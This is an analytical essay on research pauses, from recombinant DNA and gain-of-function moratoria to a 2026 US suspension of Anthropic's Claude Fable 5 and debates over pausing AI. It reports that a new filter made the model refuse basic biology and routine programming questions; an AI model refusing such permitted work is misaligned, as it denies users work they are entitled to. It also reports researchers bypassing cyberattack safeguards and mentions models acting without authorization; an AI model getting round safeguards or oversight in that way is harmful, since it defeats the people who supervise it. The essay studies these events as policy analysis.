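NIH's leadership and staff disagreed about which projects to pause. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fall under the order, then submitted only the ones they judged actually did. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to submit the full list and paused everything on it. This account comes from NIH's own statement, reposted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, which calls the staff's selection inappropriate, although they were the people best qualified to make one. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*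 (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is an odd disease to dominate a list of possible pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the suspended work concerned antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen.

In September, Reason (2025) reported that the science office had missed its deadline. The office finished more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, turns part of the pause into a ban. Federal agencies may not fund research on any biological agent if the research has "a substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. If the research only "could potentially" do so, a new independent body has to review it first. Researchers must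 state in writing which description, if either, fits their project. Each year, the new body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that answer "neither". A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science money for up to five years.

These checks are much stronger than in any earlier pause, but they depend on a distinction that experts may draw differently. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for over a decade, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology also objected, and its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should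 pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets no end date for the pause, which will last until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. The body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy gives two conflicting deadlines for the guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) and 180 days (16 January 2027). In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused, and NIH does not seem to have published its guidance by early December.

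### The life of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The 1974 letter led to a committee that lasted half a century. Berg's group had asked NIH to set up a panel on the risks, and NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee less than three months later, on 7 October, according to NORD's *NIH/Recombinant DNA Program*. The committee helped write the 1976 guidelines, oversaw the development of synthetic insulin, and then moved on to gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients.

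Gene therapy gave the committee regular work after the original fear had faded, and a chance to find out whether researchers were following the rules. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and the committee examined the case in public. NIH then asked for records from other trials using the same kind of virus and learned of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which researchers had reported to it as required. The rules had existed for more than twenty years, but nobody had been checking whether researchers followed the reporting requirement.

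By then the committee had lost much of its power. In the mid-1990s NIH's director, Harold Varmus, questioned the need for it and changed its job from approving trials to advising on them, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. It later discussed about a fifth of the 50 to 100 proposals it received each year. BioCentury's *NIH to reduce RAC's role* reports that the Institute of Medicine found in 2013 that the committee's work overlapped with that of the drug regulator and local committees, and that NIH cut the committee's reviews again. In April 2019 NIH ended the committee's roles in gene therapy and biosafety and renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC (NIH 2019).

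James Wilson, who had led the institute that ran the Gelsinger trial, wrote that the committee had done its job well and could be disbanded (Medical Xpress (2018)). The research ethics association PRIM&R agreed that NIH should remove duplicate checks but wanted the committee to keep its wider mandate, because new techniques were raising harder questions, such as whether to make changes that children would inherit. Both had a point, because by 2019 regulators knew gene therapy well enough to review a trial without a national panel, but a public forum for unfamiliar technologies was harder to replace. NExTRAC did preserve that forum.

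In May 2025, the month of Trump's order, members of NIH's Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) received emails saying that NIH was closing the committee, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026) dates the closure to June and gives the official reason as saving money. The health department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025. It had closed two in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The exact date NExTRAC ended is unclear, because its NIH page shows a charter filed in September 2025 and a final report dated November. The charter puts the committee's yearly cost, including staff, at about $421,000.

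In the summer of 2026 the government had to recruit a new national panel to judge risky experiments, a year after it closed the successor to the original panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The closure was a limited loss, because officials had not relied on the original committee in 2012 or 2014, when it still existed, and by 2025 its successor was working on how to involve patients in research. Still, the successor's members, who included Gronvall, could have helped.

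The rules and the local committees have lasted better. Universities still run the institutional biosafety committees that grew out of the 1976 guidelines, and the 2026 policy encourages them to put members of those committees on their new review panels. In August NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biological hazards, not just altered DNA. Under the proposal, the local committees would remain, and institutions would have to keep a list of members on their websites. The committees have survived because they are in constant use, like the Bangladeshi shelters that double as schools. A laboratory can't start certain experiments without a committee's approval.

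### What later pauses took from earlier ones

Definitions are the easiest thing to trace from one policy to the next. The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are nearly word for word the seven in the March 2012 policy, which resemble a list of worrying experiments that the National Academies drew up in 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted the similarity when Trump's order appeared. But officials have reused the list for a different purpose. In 2012 they used it to decide which experiments on 15 agents needed a closer look, so a vague phrase meant some paperwork for a researcher. In 2026 they apply the same phrases to every pathogen to decide which research loses its funding. That helps explain why even some supporters of tighter regulation disliked the wording, as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky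 Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports.

Some of the same people were also involved in more than one dispute. The same advisory board handled those of 2012 and 2014. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among a group that urged scientists not to edit the genes of human embryos intended for pregnancy.

Experience may have helped people call a pause more quickly. Scientists took 13 months from the first public warning to the letter of July 1974, but only about four months from Fouchier's announcement of his results to the pause of 2012. The White House also took about four months after the laboratory accidents of 2014. But the order of 2025 came five years after COVID-19 appeared, and depended more on who was president than on anything people had learned.

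Pauses have taken longer to end. The first lasted seven months, the next a year and the next more than three, and the current one has already lasted about as long as the first two together. One reason is that governments took over from scientists, and an official who lifts a pause has to write rules, consult other agencies and take the blame if something goes wrong. The pathogens in the later pauses were also more dangerous than anything in Berg's letter, so more caution was reasonable. Still, the government had a tested review procedure from 2017 and a revised one from 2024, and it replaced both instead of building on them. The scope of the pauses was fairly precise in 1974 and very precise in 2012, but has become wider and vaguer since.

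### Pauses that end and pauses that become bans

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, distinguishes technology moratoria that are soon lifted from those that become lasting bans. His examples of the first group are the moratoria on recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014, and a partial American halt to genetic screening in 2013. His examples of the second are the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty made permanent in 1963, and the moratoria on human cloning and heritable human gene editing.

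Each group has only three examples, all chosen to illustrate the point, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely a pause is to become permanent. Some of them also fit their group poorly. A 38-month pause is long for a researcher whose grant has stopped. The nuclear moratorium failed before the treaty banned tests, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed.

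Biologists stopped recombinant DNA research because of a danger that better laboratories could reduce, and many badly wanted to start again. By contrast, most people who oppose cloning a person think it wrong, or at least see no good reason for it, and a safer method would not change their minds. Gene editing of embryos raises both kinds of objection, and a voluntary norm against it did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. So a pause seems most likely to end if its organisers say which danger worries them and what precautions would be enough.

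Barnett expects a pause in AI to continue by default, because nobody could prove a new system safe. Nobody had proved recombinant DNA safe in 1975 either, but the scientists at Asilomar accepted some risk, set precautions to match it and relaxed them as they learned more. That was possible partly because they could start with harmless experiments and weakened bacteria, when a mistake would probably have had minor consequences.

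The 2025 pause began in Barnett's first group and has partly moved into the second. Some of the 40 projects may resume after the review body examines them, but any it judges dangerous will lose federal funding permanently. However, the ban is a presidential policy, not a law, so a later president could withdraw it, and it won't cover privately funded research unless Congress acts. The science office must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban has no end date.

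## The AI model suspensions of June 2026 and the case for an early pause

Biologists had been pausing and resuming research for half a century before the American government forced a leading AI model off the market. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for use in defending software against attack. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic cut off access for everyone. Katja Grace published the case for an early pause while Fable 5 was still offline, so readers could debate whether the suspension was already a first practice run for such a pause.

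### How two models went offline

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards against using Fable 5 for cyberattacks, and the government had learned of their report. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on President Trump's instructions and then sent a letter imposing export controls. Such controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad, but these also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending access for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick back that night about having to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

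The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable in existence).

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply, but that the letter gave no details of the danger. It considered the bypass narrow and said that people could get the same results from other models on the market. It warned that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Axios reports that cybersecurity experts also told the government that other leading models had the same problem. An American official said that the government had run its own tests.

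Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and several agencies spent nearly three weeks on what Axios calls a crash course in AI safety. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* mentions users who complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and some routine programming.

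By then the government had restricted a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, started the limited release on 26 June and made the model more widely available in July.

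### What officials and companies practised

The second restriction went much more smoothly than the first. Nobody lost a model they were already using, and Lutnick checked beforehand that every relevant agency had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Experience with Anthropic probably helped, which would bear out Grace's claim within a fortnight, but OpenAI might have had a similar launch without it. Delaying a launch is easier than recalling a product, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Fable 5 went offline, and that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos.

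Customers also got some practice. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that relied on the suspended models, directly or through a supplier, and to prepare to switch to other models. A company that did this will find the next suspension easier to handle, and it can test its readiness by turning a model off for an afternoon.

Officials rehearsed halting the release of finished models by companies in one country. They did not ask anyone to stop developing new ones. The order may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly, because foreign employees could not use the two models, but it did not forbid the company from training a successor. One commenter on Grace's post said that pausing release without pausing development is in many ways worse than useless. Another thought it roughly neutral, because it slightly weakens the incentive to build new models but greatly reduces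 outsiders' chances to examine what companies have. The second view seems more reasonable for an 18-day suspension, which is too short to have much of either effect.

It is also easier to check that a company has withdrawn a model than that it has stopped training one. Anybody with an account could see that Fable 5 was gone. To verify a halt in training, an inspector needs access to the company's data centres, or at least to its records of what the computers are doing, and nobody got any practice at that during the June suspensions.

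The suspensions gave no practice at reaching an agreement with China either. In October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The order may have made international agreement harder, because it took the models away from allies without warning. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatile controls undercut global safety and governance, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* points out that countries now have a stronger reason to build their own frontier models. If they do, more countries will have to agree to an international pause. It is too early to know whether any country changed its plans because of those 18 days.

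### What was still in place by December

Some of the government testing and review that people might credit to the suspensions predates them. On 2 June, ten days before the suspension order, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up secret tests run by the National Security Agency and a period of government review before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the review could last up to a month and that taking part was voluntary. Anthropic says it had already been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

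The clearest result of the suspension is a set of promises from Anthropic. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick said that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain what this meant. Anthropic gave more detail four days later. It promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with help from its staff. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways to bypass the safeguards, provide computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

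Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the bypass gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. This is probably the best example of learning from June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a minor bypass justified recalling a model and had no shared way of deciding what counted as minor. The scale will have proved useful if officials consult it the next time they consider an order.

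The government seems to have learned something similar. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report from early July that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way of approving models.

On 29 September six companies signed an accord with Trump in which they promised internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a form of self-regulation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October a new government task force began work and told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

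The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now agreed to do. By 31 December it is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord is voluntary, and it sets no date for the auditors to finish.

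Outside evaluators have also started working inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other groups. Evaluators with this access could be very useful in a real pause, because they might notice if a company secretly kept training a model.

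| Arrangement | When it began | Link to the June suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of Anthropic's models before release | About two years earlier | None, since it came first |
| Voluntary federal review of up to a month | 2 June | None, since it came first |
| Anthropic's promises to the government | 26 to 30 June | Direct |
| Faster White House work on approving models | By early July | Probable |
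| White House accord | 29 September | Unclear |
| Evaluators inside companies | October and November | Unclear |

The accord covers models that enter computer systems without authorization, whereas in June the government was worried about people misusing a model. Other events therefore probably contributed to the accord, and perhaps it would have been reached without the June suspensions.

Most of these arrangements could decay quickly because they depend on promises. South Korea put its rule on emergency test kits into regulations after MERS and could still use it five years later. In June, Anthropic asked for a similar legal basis for blocking unsafe releases, with a transparent process based on technical facts, but the government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. The only legal power officials used in June was export control, which existed beforehand and remains available. Bove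 notes that investors in Anthropic have to consider that the government could switch off the company's models again.

### Grace's case for pausing early

Grace was replying to people who want to pause AI at some point but not yet, and who usually give some combination of four reasons. The first is that if developers stop at the last possible moment, they will have the best possible AI to help with safety research during the pause. The second is that the world may have a limited amount of "pausing credit", perhaps enough for a few months, and should not use it too soon. The third is that if AI turns out not to be on the verge of disaster, the public may turn against safety measures in general, especially if the pause damaged the economy. The fourth is that the models are not dangerous yet.

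Grace did not claim to refute all of this, but presented opposing claims as at least as likely to be true. Some models already seem somewhat dangerous, nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and the models are improving very quickly. By the time everyone is confident that the current models are dangerous, it will be very late to start working on a pause. Stopping also takes time, and the danger will keep growing while people work out how to do it.

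The June suspensions give some support to the point about uncertainty. Anthropic and outside partners had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, but three days after it the government disagreed with the company about the danger. Few people on either side of the argument about pausing, however, thought Fable 5 threatened civilisation. One commenter who wanted a pause as soon as possible was 99% confident the suspended models could not end civilisation. The case for pausing now therefore depends mostly on what the next few models might do and how much an early pause would help people stop them.

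Grace expected an early pause to help a great deal. On this view, it would create more pausing credit, since many people withhold their support only because they think a pause is impossible. An early pause would show them that it is possible and leave in place the means to carry out another. The suspension of Fable 5 partly did this by showing that the American government can take a model off the market. Whether governments can stop development remains as uncertain as before.

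Grace predicted that a visible pause would encourage the public to demand more control over AI, rather than cause the backlash that critics feared. In Grace's view, the public substantially hates AI but feels powerless because people believe that technological progress can't be stopped. The Center for AI Safety cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. That is a good sign for anyone proposing a pause, but it doesn't measure whether the suspensions changed people's willingness to accept another. A commenter pointed out that AI apps have been near the top of the download charts for years, so people probably have mixed feelings.

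Ordinary users are unlikely to be the main source of opposition. If development halted, they would keep the models they already have, a much smaller sacrifice than staying at home during an epidemic. The companies and their investors would bear most of the cost.

### Dickens on waiting for human-level AI

Michael Dickens responded to the argument that better AI would help with safety research, which Grace's post did not directly answer. Dickens argued that an AI clever enough to speed up safety work is also clever enough to speed up the development of more powerful AI, and will probably be better at that, because people can measure progress in capabilities more easily than progress in safety. Recent models had improved more at mathematics and programming than at writing or philosophy, which fits this pattern. AI help with research would also make a pause harder to enforce. If research that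 used to require a team of specialists needs only one person in a garage with a good model, inspectors have far more places to search.

Dickens also expected companies to lobby much harder against stopping once AI could do most human work, because it would be enormously valuable. A company considering a pause on its own would have to weigh a certain loss of profits against a catastrophe that might not happen, or that another developer might cause anyway. Dickens doubted that anybody could judge the risk rationally under that pressure. Human-level AI might also change society so much that plans made beforehand would no longer work.

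The events of June are a small test of the argument about incentives. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic was then worth nearly a trillion dollars and preparing to go public. It obeyed the legal order within hours, which suggests that a pause will need legal force if companies disagree with the government about the risk. The refusal does not prove that money had distorted the company's judgement, since it had technical reasons to think the danger was minor and outside experts agreed.

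Dickens acknowledged that if AI starts taking people's jobs, the public will dislike it much more, and that this might create enough political will to outweigh the money. Nobody knows which of these pressures will grow faster, so it is unclear whether a pause will become harder or easier with time.

This argument about timing is separate from Grace's argument about practice. If pausing gets steadily harder, it makes sense to pause early even if nobody learns anything from it. But an early pause would then be less useful as a rehearsal, because a later pause would have to overcome opposition that the first did not face.

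### The lead over rivals

Several readers thought Grace had left out the main constraint. One said that people who worry about pausing credit usually mean the lead that a developer or country has over rivals who keep going. A country that pauses alone can stop only until the others catch up. The same reader knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months, so this objection applies mainly to pauses by one company or country.

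Suppose, to use invented figures, that American developers are six months ahead of their nearest rivals, who progress at the same speed. A one-month trial halt to American development would leave a five-month lead for a later, more important pause. To make up for the lost month, the trial would have to make each remaining month about 20% more useful. It could do so if officials without practice would have spent the first month of the later pause deciding who had to stop and how to check that they had. The trial would not be worthwhile if it taught officials only what they could have learned in a tabletop exercise.

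In some areas, the United States may have had no lead over China to give up. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that by late June two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones on cybersecurity. If the evaluations were right, restricting American models could do little to stop attackers willing to use Chinese ones. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that the restrictions endangered the country's strategy for winning the AI race. Dean Ball, another former adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that cutting off foreign access to the best models so abruptly showed that the government's decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind its AI export programme.

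### Pauses that backfire and pauses that never end

A reader who was unsure about early pauses thought an early pause was about as likely to raise the chance of another pause as to lower it. In this reader's view, an early pause is bad if it comes when the immediate risk is low and either lets China catch up or lets powerful interests argue, perhaps correctly, that it achieved little.

The suspension of Fable 5 fits part of this description. Critics could say that other models had the same weakness, and Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass. The order might still have prevented harm, but nobody can show that it did. The complaints came mostly from investors, executives and Trump's allies in the technology industry. One venture capitalist told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish", meaning that investors would value AI companies less. The damage to trust after the 1976 swine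 flu campaign also seems to have been greatest among people with influence, who decide whether a government tries again.

However, many of the critics objected to how the government acted, not to regulation itself. Several told Axios that they wanted clear rules instead of sudden decisions. A pause with published reasons and a known end date might therefore have annoyed them less, which is an argument for planning one before it is needed.

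Other opponents worry that a pause would never end. One commenter compared AI with nuclear power, arguing that a government body created to prevent accidents has every reason to keep a technology on hold and no reason to let it proceed. On this view, lasting infrastructure is a drawback of a pause rather than a benefit. The Fable 5 suspension ended after 18 days, but it is a poor test of this worry because no permanent regulator was involved and the officials who imposed it also wanted American AI to succeed.

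The controls also ended quickly because Anthropic could repair a specific fault and the government could test the repair. The moratorium on recombinant DNA that led to Asilomar was short for a similar reason. A pause meant to prevent people from losing control of AI would be much harder to lift this way, since there is no agreed test for that danger. Barnett expects an AI pause to continue by default, which seems more plausible for this kind of pause than for a recall over a faulty safeguard.

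A third critic believed that the June restrictions already amounted to a pause, and predicted that it would produce nothing of value for AI safety. That was too pessimistic, since Anthropic built a better filter and several companies began work on a common severity scale. But both are measures against misuse, and neither needed a long halt to development.

### Whether governments need the practice

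The suspension of Fable 5 also allowed Grace's critics to argue that the government may not need a rehearsal if it can remove a leading model on the day it decides to. One reader thought that officials could get about 80% of the way to a domestic pause by telling the large American developers to stop, and could work out the details later. The reader thought an agreement with China would take longer, but probably not so long that China would catch up completely, and that the United States could threaten to restart if China refused to join. The reader still agreed with Grace that people should work towards a pause as soon as possible, because political will takes time to build.

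In June, though, the government already had an export control law, a new executive order and two years of contact with Anthropic's testers. Its response was also clumsy. A ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone, and the government then took nearly three weeks to decide how to end it. So the evidence suggests that a government can stop a release quickly without much practice, but practice might help it choose a suitable rule and lift it sensibly.

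Others replied that speed in an emergency is useful only if the emergency comes with a warning, and that a warning frightening enough to make governments act together might arrive too late or never. Another reader expected the process to be slow without such a warning. Supporters would first persuade politicians and the public, then write detailed proposals, and then go through at least two rounds of negotiation between countries. The resulting agreement might not take effect for another two years, and the events of June did not shorten any of these steps.

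### Conditional pauses and agreed limits

In a conditional pause, each developer promises to stop if the others do, which is meant to keep rivals from catching up with those that stop. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. OpenAI favoured an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary. About 110 people planned to march to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 11 July to ask the companies' leaders to promise publicly to stop if the others did.

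Such promises commit companies to little until somebody can verify that the others have stopped, because each company can say it is willing and wait for the rest. The promises also need to specify what would trigger a pause and what would end it, and one of Grace's readers thought that no pause would achieve anything without a framework for this. Much of the preparation, including developing ways to track the chips used for training, can be done without a pause. If it is finished first, an early pause would test an existing system and would be less likely to be improvised, as the June suspensions were.

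On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more specific version. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Setting limits in advance would address one of the main criticisms of the 1976 vaccination campaign, that officials never said what evidence would change their plan.

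Whether the limit works then depends on how people measure ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. If Kaplan is right, a company could stay under the limit while its models became much more powerful. The disagreement is useful because the companies can investigate it now, before any release depends on the answer.

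### What a trial pause would have to measure

A deliberate trial could be much smaller than the pause Grace wants. For example, the largest American developers might stop all big training runs for two weeks, with outside inspectors present and a fixed end date. The organisers would have to publish their predictions beforehand, including how many hours each company would take to stop and what the halt would cost, because otherwise almost any result could pass for success.

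The most important thing to measure would be whether inspectors can detect cheating. The organisers could secretly arrange for some companies to keep a few training runs going, and see whether the inspectors found them. Even if inspectors found all ten of ten hidden runs, they could still be missing up to 26% of such runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%. Real cheats would also try harder to hide than companies taking part in a test.

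Measuring the safety benefit would require companies to name the research they planned to do during the halt and report how much they finished, compared with an ordinary fortnight. Two weeks is probably too short to see any change in the lead over foreign rivals, so the organisers would have to estimate it from lost computing time and delayed releases. They would also need to survey the public before the trial, just after it and a year later. Whether companies agreed to take part again would be better evidence of their acceptance than their answers to a survey.

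Grace's central claim is about the second attempt, so one trial could not test it. The organisers would need to repeat the halt about a year later, preferably with little notice and some new staff, and see whether it went faster and inspectors missed less. If some companies joined only the second time, their performance would give a rough idea of how the others would have done without the first halt. The comparison would be weak, because there are few large developers and the most willing would probably join first, but no evidence of this kind exists yet.

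The trial would also have to end on time. The influenza researchers' pause of 2012 lasted far longer than planned, and a similar overrun would confirm the fear that an AI pause would become permanent. Even a well-run trial that ended on time would not test the international part unless Chinese developers joined, perhaps by letting foreign inspectors into one data centre in exchange for access to an American one.

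A two-week halt that everyone knows will end puts far less pressure on a company than an open-ended one that threatens most of its value. If developers managed the short halt easily, that would be only weak evidence that they could manage a long one. If they failed, even with plenty of notice and little at stake, governments would have good reason to doubt that they could enforce a longer pause in an emergency.
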